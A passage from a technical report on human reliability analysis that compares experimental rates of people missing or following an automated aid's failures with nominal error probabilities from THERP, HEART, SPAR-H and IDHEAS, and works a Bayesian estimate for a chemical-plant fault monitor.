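| Uncertain words highlighted | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Answer removed | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

Removing the answer produced the clearest trade-off between commission errors and overrides. On the jar task, commission errors fell by 0.28 and overrides rose by 0.24, both statistically significant changes. On the logic questions, the rise in overrides could have been due to chance. The disclaimer seemed to reduce both errors on the logic questions, but the drop in overrides was not significant, and the disclaimer did not clearly help on the jar task.

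Whether a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is right. If r is that share and a commission error is C times as harmful as an override error, the measure reduces harm when

C × (1 − r) × (fall in commission) > r × (rise in override)

If commission errors and overrides of correct advice are equally harmful, removing the answer helps with the logic questions only when the advice is right less than about 70% of the time, and with the jars only when it is right less than 54% of the time. If the advice is right 95% of the time, removing the answer helps only if a commission error is at least 8 times as harmful as an override for the logic questions, and at least 16 times as harmful for the jars.

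Because these rates cover only disagreements, r must be the share of disagreements in which the aid is right. That share can be far below the aid's overall accuracy. If an aid that is 95% accurate and a person who is 90% accurate err independently on yes-or-no questions, the aid is right in only 68% of their disagreements.

Commission errors may well deserve more weight than overrides of correct alerts. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this case for India's community health workers. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, while one who accepts a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. The argument depends on that fallback being available. If a clinic has cut supervision because it has the chatbot, or if an alert was the only sign of an emergency, an override can do as much harm as a commission error.

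Measures that increase trust can lead people to accept more wrong advice as well as more correct advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), question-answering teams switched to a correct answer 82% of the time when two AIs agreed on it, compared with an average of 68%. But when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

Better information about individual recommendations may reduce both errors. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones when they saw the AI's confidence or the AI asked them questions, though they still tended to follow it when it was wrong.

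### Reporting the two errors together

A single score can hide the trade-off. Bo and colleagues divide the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice, and a higher ratio is better. Removing the answer raised this ratio for the jars from 1.07 to 1.18, even though the override rate more than tripled. *Adjust for Trust* compares conditions by total inappropriate reliance. Like the pooled rate of omission and commission errors, this total holds only for the mix of cases in the experiment.

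An analyst should therefore report the commission and override rates separately, with and without the measure, and give the number of opportunities and the interval for each rate. The analyst can then calculate the expected errors for the real system. If the advice on the logic questions were right in 95% of disagreements, removing the answer would raise errors from about 35 to 42 per 100 disagreements. If the advice were right in only half of them, removing the answer would lower errors from 45 to about 40.

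## Comparing observed rates with the nominal values of human reliability methods

An analyst who has no data on an aid usually starts with a nominal HEP from a published method. Engineers wrote most of these methods for operators who read gauges, follow procedures and check each other's work, so the nearest entry may describe a different event from the one in the risk model. In most of the experiments, people missed 40% to 80% of the events an aid failed to flag and followed 20% to 80% of its wrong advice. The nominal values an analyst could plausibly look up for the same failures range from 0.00002 to 1.

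### Checking another person's work

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the method in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Its entry for a "checker" looks like the obvious choice for a person who reviews an aid's output:

| Type of check | Probability that the checker misses an error |
|---|---|
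| Routine check, with written materials | 0.1 |
| Routine check, without written materials | 0.2 |
| One-off check, with something to alert the checker | 0.05 |
| Check that takes active participation, such as a special measurement | 0.01 |
| Check by the second member of a two-person team on a routine task | 0.5 |

Each value has an error factor of 5, so the uncertainty range around 0.1 runs from 0.02 to 0.5. THERP treats the tabulated value as the median of a lognormal distribution, so the mean is higher, at 0.16, and a risk model that works with means should use that figure. The students in the simulated life-support plant followed a wrong diagnosis at a rate of 0.43, which is inside the range, but the distribution gives only about a 7% chance of an HEP that high.

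The values were meant to be approximate. In an earlier draft of the handbook, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) list their sources as nuclear plants, simulators, process industries, military data, field studies, artificial tasks and expert opinion. They considered the results good enough to compare designs within a plant and to make "gross comparisons among plants".

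The choice of row matters more than the error factor, since the highest value is 50 times the lowest. Someone who works with an aid throughout a task is more like the second member of a two-person team than an inspector who reviews the work afterward with a checklist. The row for the second team member gives 0.5, which is well within the experimental range.

### HEART and the choice of task

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, dates from 1986. The analyst picks one of a short list of generic tasks, each with a nominal HEP, and multiplies it for every condition that makes errors more likely:

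HEP = nominal HEP × [1 + (m₁ − 1) × p₁] × [1 + (m₂ − 1) × p₂] × ...

Here m is the condition's maximum multiplier and p is the analyst's judgment, from 0 to 1, of how fully the condition applies.

The original list has no condition for relying on an aid, so the analyst needs to substitute other conditions. Two candidates are a mismatch between perceived and real risk (m = 4) and little or no independent checking of the output (m = 3). If each applies at half strength, the multipliers are 2.5 and 2, and the nominal HEP rises fivefold.

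| Generic task | Nominal HEP | With both conditions at half strength |
|---|---|---|
| Complex task requiring a high level of understanding and skill | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Fairly simple task done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Routine, highly practiced, rapid task requiring little skill | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Responding to a system command with help from an automated system that interprets the situation accurately | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

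The last task cannot apply to an omission or commission error because it assumes that the automated system is right, although it is the only task that mentions automation. The nominal HEPs of the other three tasks vary by a factor of eight before the analyst adjusts for the conditions. At full strength, the two conditions would multiply the nominal HEP by 12, which would raise the second task's HEP above 1.

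An analyst who already knows the experimental results could choose the "scant attention" task and arrive at 0.45, so agreement between that value and the observed rate would not independently support either figure.

### Values for misleading information

SPAR-H, a simpler method for nuclear plants, comes closer to describing an aid that is wrong. Its worksheets, reproduced in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), start from an error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst then multiplies this value by a factor for each of eight conditions, such as stress, training and interface quality.

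A missing or misleading interface has a multiplier of 50, so the HEP for a diagnosis based on a wrong display is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. The analyst gets this value only by rating the interface as it is when the aid fails. An analyst who rates it "good" because the aid is usually right would multiply by 0.5 instead and get 0.005.

When three or more conditions are unfavorable, SPAR-H uses a formula that keeps the result below 1:

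HEP = N × F / [N × (F − 1) + 1]

N is the nominal HEP and F is the product of the factors. With a misleading interface (50), high stress (2) and moderate complexity (2), F is 200. If N is 0.01, multiplying it by F would give an impossible HEP of 2, while the formula gives 0.67. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds of error by F, as suggested earlier for adjusting laboratory rates.

In the Cause-Based Decision Tree method, from the US power industry's research institute, analysts answer a series of yes-or-no questions about each way a diagnosis can fail. In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, Boring and Gertman (2016) explain two trees that correspond roughly to omission and commission errors.

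One tree covers cues that operators fail to attend to. For a busy operator who has to monitor a reading on the front panel, the HEP is 0.015 without an alarm and 0.00075 with one. The highest value in the tree, for an unalarmed reading on a back panel, is 0.03. Boring and Gertman explain that the higher values for monitoring reflect operators looking too seldom to catch the critical value in time, not failing to look at all.

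The other tree covers cues that differ from what the procedure leads operators to expect:

| What protects the crew | HEP |
|---|---|
| A warning in the procedure that the cue may differ | 0.003 |
| No warning, but simulator training on the same misleading cue | 0.01 |
| Only general training that should reveal the cue as wrong | 0.1 |
| None of these | 1 |

The choice between 0.1 and 1 depends on how much general training can achieve. Boring and Gertman advise against assuming that busy operators will work out from general knowledge how a particular instrument misleads in an unusual situation. Their guidance suggests using 1 for a rare failure of an aid if training has not covered that failure.

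### How IDHEAS builds its base values

The NRC developed its newer IDHEAS family of methods partly because many older methods were based on little data. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, describes a large literature review covering plant operations, simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgment.

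Xing and colleagues sorted the data into 27 tables. Three contain base HEPs, which depend on how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Another 17 contain weights for conditions such as multitasking, fatigue and time pressure. Analysts produce values for a working method by organizing the data points, separating error rates that combine several components, estimating the lowest HEP for each type of failure, and checking that the results are reasonable.

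This structure suits aid failures better than a list of tasks does. A wrong diagnosis on a screen is unreliable information, so the analyst can start from a base HEP for that condition. But the quality of that value depends on the studies it is based on, and some values are expert estimates. The NRC had a structured expert panel estimate the HEPs in its IDHEAS method for control-room crews responding to disturbances while the plant is generating power.

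One expert value is especially relevant. It puts the probability that operators discount critical data, once a bias has formed, at 0.25. This is only part of a commission HEP, because some people never obtain the data that contradict the aid:

HEP(commission) = (1 − e) + e × d

Here e is the probability that the person obtains the contradicting data, and d is the probability that they then discount or misread the data. The formula assumes that anyone who lacks the data follows the aid. If e is 0.75 and d is 0.25, the HEP is 0.44. An analyst who entered 0.25 as the whole HEP would be assuming that everyone obtains the data.

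### Which nominal values match the experiments

| Event | Nominal value | Observed rate | Like with like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A busy person without an aid misses a reading | 0.015 to 0.03, attention tree | 0.03, flight students | Roughly |
| A busy person misses a reading that the aid did not flag | 0.015 to 0.03, same tree | 0.41 to 0.67, students and multitask participants | No: the tree does not allow for reliance on the aid |
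| A person acts on a misleading alert or diagnosis | 0.1 to 1, misleading-cue tree; 0.5, SPAR-H | 0.14 to 1, plant students and pilots | Yes, if the person could have found the contradiction |
| A person has the contradicting data and sides with the aid | 0.25, IDHEAS | At least 0.31, plant students | Nearly: the students may have misread the data |
| A checker misses an error in another person's work | 0.1 to 0.2, THERP | 0.14 to 1, same experiments | Only partly: the aid, not a colleague, produced the error |

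The first two rows have the same nominal value because the attention tree has no branch for an alarm that fails to sound. The value is close to the flight students' miss rate without an aid, and far below their miss rate when an aid stayed silent. The older values may therefore be sound for unaided work and wrong mainly for people who have come to rely on an aid. The students' unaided rate is based on about seven misses, so the match with the nominal value could be partly luck.

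The attention tree can mislead an analyst even more if the alarm is the aid. The value of 0.00075 is for an operator who has a working alarm. An analyst who used it for an event in which the alarm is silent would get an omission HEP more than 500 times lower than the students' rate.

The first plant experiment provides a comparison for the IDHEAS value of 0.25, which came from expert judgment. Eleven students opened every reading they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis, while 24 students caught the error. Even if all 24 had also opened every reading, the error rate among students with complete information would still be 11 of 35, or 0.31 (exact interval 0.17 to 0.49), and the IDHEAS value is well inside that interval. But the later plant experiment suggests that students with complete information more often misread the data than knowingly discounted them, so the two numbers may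 agree even though the experts had a different mechanism in mind.

The HEP from the misleading-cue tree depends heavily on how the analyst classifies people's training. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine knew in general how to recognize an engine fire, so their HEP would be 0.1. Under Boring and Gertman's stricter advice, it would be 1, the rate observed in the experiment.

### Errors that nuclear operators left uncorrected

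Risk models also need a probability that someone corrects an error before it does harm. In the Cause-Based Decision Tree method, the analyst can multiply an HEP by 0.1 if operators review their own work and by 0.5 if there is an extra crew member. Park and colleagues compared these multipliers with records of licensed Korean operators training in full-scale simulators. They counted each error as one opportunity for correction, by either the operator or a colleague.

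| Type of error | Uncorrected, digital control rooms | Exact 95% interval | Uncorrected, analog control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25% to 65% | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| Interpreting the situation | 1 of 1 | 3% to 100% | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Planning and directing the response | 106 of 146 (73%) | 65% to 80% | 60 of 83 (72%) |
| Carrying out actions | 67 of 77 (87%) | 77% to 94% | 11 of 20 (55%) |

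The intervals are somewhat too narrow because one crew could contribute several errors. The higher share of uncorrected actions in digital rooms is still unlikely to be due to chance. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra work of finding and arranging screens may be responsible. Digital displays may also have made it easier to correct mistakes in gathering information, but the counts for those mistakes are too small to establish this.

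Operators working alone on simplified simulators corrected few of their errors. Licensed operators left 40 of 52 errors (77%) uncorrected on the simpler simulator and 24 of 27 (89%) on the more complex one. Nuclear engineering students left 62 of 68 (91%) and all 82, respectively. Lone operators left 72% to 83% of their planning errors uncorrected, so if an extra crew member halved that share, crews should have left about 40% uncorrected, but they left 73%. The simulators differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of a second person, but Park and colleagues conclude that the multipliers of 0.1 and 0.5 "may need to be adjusted".

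These figures are not directly comparable with THERP's 0.1, which applies to someone who carries out a check. Park and colleagues' counts may include errors that nobody looked at, and crews may have ignored some harmless ones. If a person who looks catches 90% of errors, as THERP assumes for routine checks with written materials, someone would have looked at about 30% of planning errors, since crews corrected 27% of them. For actions, the figure would be about 14%. THERP's value could therefore be right for checks that are carried out but far too optimistic for checks that are required but not carried out.

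No aid had misled these operators, so the uncorrected shares are not omission or commission HEPs either, but they are relevant to the later recovery term in the event tree. Some operators noticed a mistake within seconds and fixed it. Others found it only when a procedure brought them back to the same task or a related one, as in all three corrections on the more complex simulator. An analyst who wants to credit recovery from an aid's failure should therefore look for a later step that makes the operator read the same quantity from a source other than the aid.

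### Automation that worked

Park and colleagues also analyzed whether automation affects error rates. Twenty licensed operators and 20 students started up a simulated reactor, sometimes with automatic control of the rods that regulate its power and sometimes with manual control. The researchers estimated that an error was 2.7 times as likely on automated tasks as on manual ones. The ratio was 4.1 for students and 1.7 for licensed operators.

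The ratios for students and for all participants combined were statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the ratio for licensed operators was not significant even at that level. Park and colleagues suggest that expertise may cancel the effect, but the operators' ratio of 1.7 is also compatible with a real increase among professionals.

While the automation correctly raised the reactor's power, many students stopped watching the core temperature, which they had to keep below 399°C to avoid an automatic shutdown. Their errors show that when automation frees people's attention, they do not always use it to monitor something else. Because the automation never missed an event or gave wrong advice, an analyst should not multiply an omission or commission HEP by 2.7 or 4.1.

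### Whether checking values suit aid failures

The nominal value of 0.1 is probably too low for a person checking an aid. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) examined checks at a British nuclear site and found that two-person checks had become habitual, with little real scrutiny. Some staff assumed that someone else would catch errors, and some hesitated to challenge senior colleagues. Watson and Sides are consultants promoting their own framework for improving checks, but that framework is not the basis for their wider point that industries rely on these checks despite little evidence that they work. A systematic review they cite found too little evidence to support or reject double-checking medicines.

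Human reliability methods also treat a check as more likely to fail when the first person tells the second what to expect. An automated aid creates the same problem whenever it displays its answer before the person has looked at the case. The aid may also be right for months, which gives the person less reason to look at the case closely than if they were checking a colleague who makes occasional mistakes.

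However, the experiments may exaggerate the difference between observed rates and nominal values. Many used students with a few hours of practice. THERP's routine checks include easily verified items such as valve positions and written lists, whereas about half of the readers got some medical cases wrong even without an aid.

Inexperience cannot explain all of the gap, because pilots and radiologists also missed or accepted many of the aid's failures. The frequency of planted failures can make the laboratory rates too low instead of too high, so their use is a weaker objection to those rates than it seems.

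Most experiments have no second barrier, whereas in a plant or hospital a colleague, a later test or a warning light may catch the error. This is a good reason not to treat an experimental HEP as the probability of an accident. The lack of later barriers does not explain why the rates exceed 0.1, because THERP's value also describes a single check, before any later barrier. An analyst who lowers the HEP for later barriers and then includes them in the event tree will count them twice.

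Some observed rates come close to the checking values. Plant students followed a wrong diagnosis only 5% of the time when they had just learned from an earlier one that the aid could fail. Intensive care physicians failed to stop 17% of dangerous doses, which were extreme enough to recognize at a glance.

A value near 0.1 is therefore defensible if the aid's output is easy to verify, the person can check it against a separate source without relying on the aid, and the operator can show that staff actually make the comparison. Otherwise, the misleading-information values in SPAR-H and the decision trees are a better starting point for commission errors. None of the methods matches omission errors as well, so analysts have to rely on experiments for those. For an aid that gives 20 wrong recommendations a year, raising the HEP from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the predicted number of commission errors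 from two to ten.

Recent work on AI in nuclear safety does little to narrow the choice. For example, Stein warns about regulators who come to trust an accurate tool, which gives analysts a reason to include the failure event in a risk model but no probability to assign to it.

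## Building an estimate for a particular system: a worked example

Suppose a chemical plant installs a monitor that watches its sensors, flags faults and recommends a response to each one, while an operator decides what to do. The plant wants to know how many faults its operators will miss or mishandle in a year, with and without the monitor. Every input in this table is an invention:

| Input | Invented value |
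|---|---|
| Real faults per year | 50 |
| Faults the monitor does not flag | 2% |
| Correct alerts that operators override | 3% |
| Faults operators miss without the monitor | 10% |
| Flagged faults with a wrong recommendation | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations that operators follow | 40% |
| Wrong response despite a right recommendation | 1% |
| Wrong response without the monitor, to faults operators notice | 4% |
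| Simulator test of unflagged faults | 4 of 20 operators miss the fault |

The analyst can work through the estimate in seven steps:

1. State each human failure event, including the aid's failure and the deadline for a response.
2. Choose the studies with the closest task, aid and users.
3. Set a starting range from their error rates.
4. Adjust the range for this aid and this staff.
5. Express the range as a probability distribution.
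6. Plant failures of the aid in a simulator and count the errors.
7. Update the distribution and put the result in the event tree.

### Stating the events

The omission event is "operator does not start a response within ten minutes of a fault, given that the monitor is silent". The plant's engineers should set the time limit, because they know how long a fault takes to do damage. The other events are overriding a correct alert, following a wrong recommendation, and choosing a wrong response despite a correct recommendation. False alerts would need a separate tree, because they lead to needless shutdowns instead of missed faults.

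The simulator test has to use the same criterion for failure as the risk model. In *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, Groth, Smith and colleagues used results from four nuclear crews to update HEPs from the SPAR-H method. In one scenario, the crews had to isolate a ruptured steam generator and control its pressure before a relief valve opened. One crew failed by that criterion, but three failed if they also had to finish within 40 minutes. The update raised the SPAR-H HEP from 0.17 to 0.21 under the first criterion and to 0.50 under the second.

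### Choosing a starting distribution

In the closest experiments, people monitored automated gauges while doing other tasks, and the omission rates were 0.41 and 0.67. The plant differs from these experiments in two ways, which have opposite effects on the omission rate. Its faults stay on the display for minutes instead of seconds, so operators have more chances to see them. But its monitor misses only 2% of faults, so operators have less reason to look. Nobody has measured a multiplier for either difference in a plant like this one, so the analyst centers the estimate near the lower rate, at 0.40, and keeps the range wide.

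A beta distribution suits this purpose because it covers only values between 0 and 1, and Beta(a, b) carries about as much information as a errors and b successes. Its mean is a / (a + b). The analyst chooses Beta(2, 3), which has a mean of 0.40 and a 90% interval from 0.10 to 0.75. It gives only about a 5% chance that operators miss fewer than 10% of unflagged faults. That seems reasonable, since they miss 10% without the monitor, and a monitor is unlikely to make them look harder.

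### Planting one failure per operator

Twenty operators each work through what looks like an ordinary training session. The monitor correctly flags several faults and then misses one. Four operators fail to respond to the missed fault within ten minutes.

Planting five failures per operator would produce 100 opportunities instead of 20, but the first-failure effect would make them harder to interpret. If operators miss 20% of first failures and 5% of later ones, as the students in Reichenbach's plant simulation did with wrong diagnoses, the average over five failures is

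(0.20 + 4 × 0.05) / 5 = 0.08

This monitor misses one fault a year across the whole plant. When it does, most operators will be seeing it fail for the first time, so an error probability of 0.08 would be far too low.

Each operator's five responses would also be correlated. If the correlation were 0.24, as calculated for Skitka's students, the 100 opportunities would provide only about as much information as 51 independent ones. If each operator faces only one failure, the analyst needs neither correction. But if operators handle faults as a crew, each crew provides one opportunity, and 20 operators might make up only five crews.

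The plant should still spread several different faults across the operators. *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability* (Greco, Podofillini and Dang, 2021) uses hypothetical data to show why. Crews fail to diagnose 3 of 50 tube ruptures and 7 of 50 small coolant leaks. An analyst who pools these results gets 10 failures in 100 and an interval that keeps narrowing around 0.10 as data accumulate, even if neither scenario has that rate. Greco and colleagues instead let the HEP vary between scenarios and between crews, so more data improve the estimate of that variation without reducing it to zero.

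Twenty operators are too few to fit such a model well, but the analyst can still look at the results by fault. If the plant tested four faults with five operators each, and all four misses came from the same fault, a single HEP would not describe any of the four faults accurately.

### Updating the estimate

To update a beta distribution, the analyst adds the errors to the first parameter and the successes to the second:

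Beta(2 + 4, 3 + 16) = Beta(6, 19)

mean = 6 / 25 = 0.24

The 90% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.39. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.05, 6, 19) and BETA.INV(0.95, 6, 19) give its endpoints. The starting distribution counts as five operators and the test as 20, so the new mean lies much closer to the observed 0.20 than to the original 0.40.

A more confident starting distribution could have outweighed the test data. Groth and colleagues set the first parameter to 0.5 and choose the second so that the mean matches the HEP from an existing method. If the analyst had done this with 0.015, a nominal value for a busy operator monitoring a reading, the starting distribution would have been Beta(0.5, 32.8), which carries as much weight as testing 33 operators. Four misses in 20 would then raise the HEP only to 0.08. But under that distribution, four or more misses would occur in only about one in 180 such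 tests. A result that unlikely is a reason to discard the starting distribution rather than average it with the data. Under Beta(2, 3), four or fewer misses would occur about a quarter of the time.

When new evidence arrives, the analyst starts from the updated distribution. Service data will accumulate slowly because the monitor misses only about one fault a year. If the HEP is 0.24, the plant has a 38% chance of going four years without an operator missing an unflagged fault, so a clean record over that period is only weak evidence of a lower HEP. A software update can also change which faults the monitor misses. The analyst might then halve both of the distribution's parameters, which keeps the mean at 0.24 but widens the interval, and run a new test.

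*A Bayesian two-stage approach to integrate simulator data and expert judgment* (Greco, Podofillini and Dang, 2023) proposes a more formal way to combine simulator results with expert judgment and link the outcome to evidence from a particular plant.

### The event tree for missed faults

Each year the monitor flags 49 of the 50 faults and stays silent on one:

| Branch | Calculation | Missed faults per year |
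|---|---|---|
| Monitor silent, operator misses the fault | 50 × 0.02 × 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Monitor alerts, operator overrides | 50 × 0.98 × 0.03 | 1.47 |
| **Total with the monitor** | | **1.71** |
| **Total without the monitor** | 50 × 0.10 | **5.00** |

The monitor prevents a net of about 3.3 missed faults a year. It prevents 3.43 misses among the 49 faults it flags, but on the one fault it does not flag, it adds 0.14 misses to the 0.10 expected from operators working alone.

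These last two figures assume that unflagged faults are as easy to notice as flagged ones. If they are harder to notice, operators working alone would miss more than 10% of them, and the monitor's silence would add less than 0.14 to the probability of a miss. The plant can check this by giving the same planted faults to a second group of operators with the monitor switched off.

The decision to install the monitor does not depend on the omission HEP. Before testing anyone, the plant could have calculated that even if operators missed every unflagged fault, the total would be 1 + 1.47 = 2.47, about half the total without the monitor.

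### Adding wrong recommendations

An operator who responds to an alert can still respond wrongly. After the overrides, operators act on 47.53 flagged faults a year:

| Branch | Calculation | Wrong responses per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation, operator follows it | 47.53 × 0.05 × 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Right recommendation, operator responds wrongly | 47.53 × 0.95 × 0.01 | 0.45 |

With the missed faults, this makes 3.11 failures a year. Without the monitor, operators would miss 5 faults and respond wrongly to 4% of the 45 they noticed, or 1.8, for a total of 6.8. This total is the right comparison for 3.11, because the earlier figure of 5 includes only missed faults. The tree leaves out wrong responses to unflagged faults that operators notice, which would add about 0.03 to the 3.11.

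To see which inputs matter, the analyst changes one at a time and recalculates the total:

| Input | Range tried | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts overridden | 1% to 10% | 2.2 to 6.4 |
| Commission HEP | 0.06 to 0.86 | 2.3 to 4.2 |
| Flagged faults with a wrong recommendation | 2% to 10% | 2.6 to 4.0 |
| Wrong response despite a right recommendation | 0.5% to 2% | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Faults not flagged | 1% to 5% | 3.0 to 3.4 |
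| Omission HEP | 0.11 to 0.39 | 3.0 to 3.3 |

The number of faults per year scales both totals equally, so it does not affect the comparison. The commission HEP range is the one calculated earlier from four experiments with a simulated life-support plant. The analyst chose the other ranges by judgment, except the one for the omission HEP, and different choices could change the order.

The omission HEP, which took 20 operators to measure, affects the total least. Across its starting range of 0.10 to 0.75, the total varies only from 3.0 to 3.6. The override rate has the largest effect, and if operators override more than about 11% of correct alerts, the monitor no longer reduces failures. This rate is also easier to measure, because operators receive 49 correct alerts a year and the plant can review its own records without staging test events.

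The order of importance changes if the faults the monitor misses are the most dangerous. If missing one of them does 20 times as much harm as any other failure, the share of faults not flagged becomes the most important input, followed by the omission HEP, and the simulator test is worth its cost.

### How many planted failures a claim needs

A plant may want to show that its HEP is below some limit. If nobody errs in n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on the HEP is

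upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend an approximation to surgeons who report no complications. When n is above 30, the upper limit is about 3/n. The exact formula gives these numbers of planted failures:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests needed with no errors | Tests needed with one error |
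|---|---|---|
| HEP below 0.20 | 14 | 22 |
| HEP below 0.10 | 29 | 46 |
| HEP below 0.05 | 59 | 93 |
| HEP below 0.01 | 299 | 473 |

A good plant can easily fail such a test. If the true HEP is 0.05, the chance that 29 operators in a row make no error is only 23%. A reasonable chance of proving an HEP below 0.10 therefore requires either a true HEP well below 0.05 or a test that uses more operators and allows some errors.

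Supporting a claimed error probability of 0.01 requires 299 operators who each face one unexpected failure and all catch it, and few plants employ that many. Training records also provide relevant cases slowly. Park and colleagues had 165 records from three years of training in digital nuclear control rooms, but these contained only 12 opportunities to diagnose a fault. Although the crews made no errors in those 12, the Bayesian calculation in the report still gives an upper limit of 0.145 on the error probability.

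If the risk model needs such a low figure, the plant should add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the operator. Suppose the plant can accept only 0.01 missed unflagged faults a year. With an HEP of 0.24, it could add an alarm that uses separate sensors and catches 96% of the faults that the monitor misses, since 0.24 × 0.04 is just under 0.01. Engineers can test an alarm on thousands of recorded faults, whereas an operator tested that often would learn to expect them.

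An upper limit is also a poor input for the event tree. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result more and more pessimistic. If two separate safeguards each pass 29 tests without error, multiplying their upper limits gives a joint failure probability of about 0.01. If the analyst instead starts from a uniform distribution for each safeguard's failure probability and combines the full distributions, the 95% upper limit on the joint probability is about 0.004.

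*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends using the whole updated distribution, with a starting distribution that reflects what is already known, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". When there are no errors, the estimate depends heavily on the starting distribution. Had all 20 operators caught the planted fault, the mean HEP would have been 0.08 starting from Beta(2, 3), 0.05 from a uniform distribution and 0.02 from the Jeffreys prior. The last two differ by about a factor of two, even though both are meant to assume almost nothing.

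### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling the denominators | The "HEP" falls when the aid improves, although people behave as before | 0.24 misses / 50 faults = 0.005 |
| Leaving out the unaided baseline | The report gives no error rate for the same faults without the aid | The monitor gets the blame for 0.24 misses a year instead of 0.14 |
| Announcing the test | Operators open many more readings than on an ordinary shift | The rate may fall to the unaided 0.10 or lower |
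| Crediting a second checker who sees the same advice | The tree multiplies two human terms that rely on one display | 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.06 |
| Averaging unlike studies | The studies' own rates lie far outside the interval around their average | A narrow range around 0.40 replaces 0.10 to 0.75 |

The first operators tested often tell their colleagues about the silent monitor, so the later ones arrive prepared. Testing everyone within a few days and using several different faults makes this less likely. If the miss rate falls steadily from the first operators to the last, word has probably spread, and the analyst should rely on the early results.

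A second checker may still help, but the plant has to measure how much. It could randomly assign operators to work alone or with a partner and count how often individuals and pairs miss the planted fault. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey used this design in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, with 36 people in a simulated chemical-plant control room. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments on whether people monitor less when they share the task, and whether feedback on their individual performance prevents this. If operators with partners check less, even two people looking at separate displays will catch fewer faults than their individual HEPs predict.
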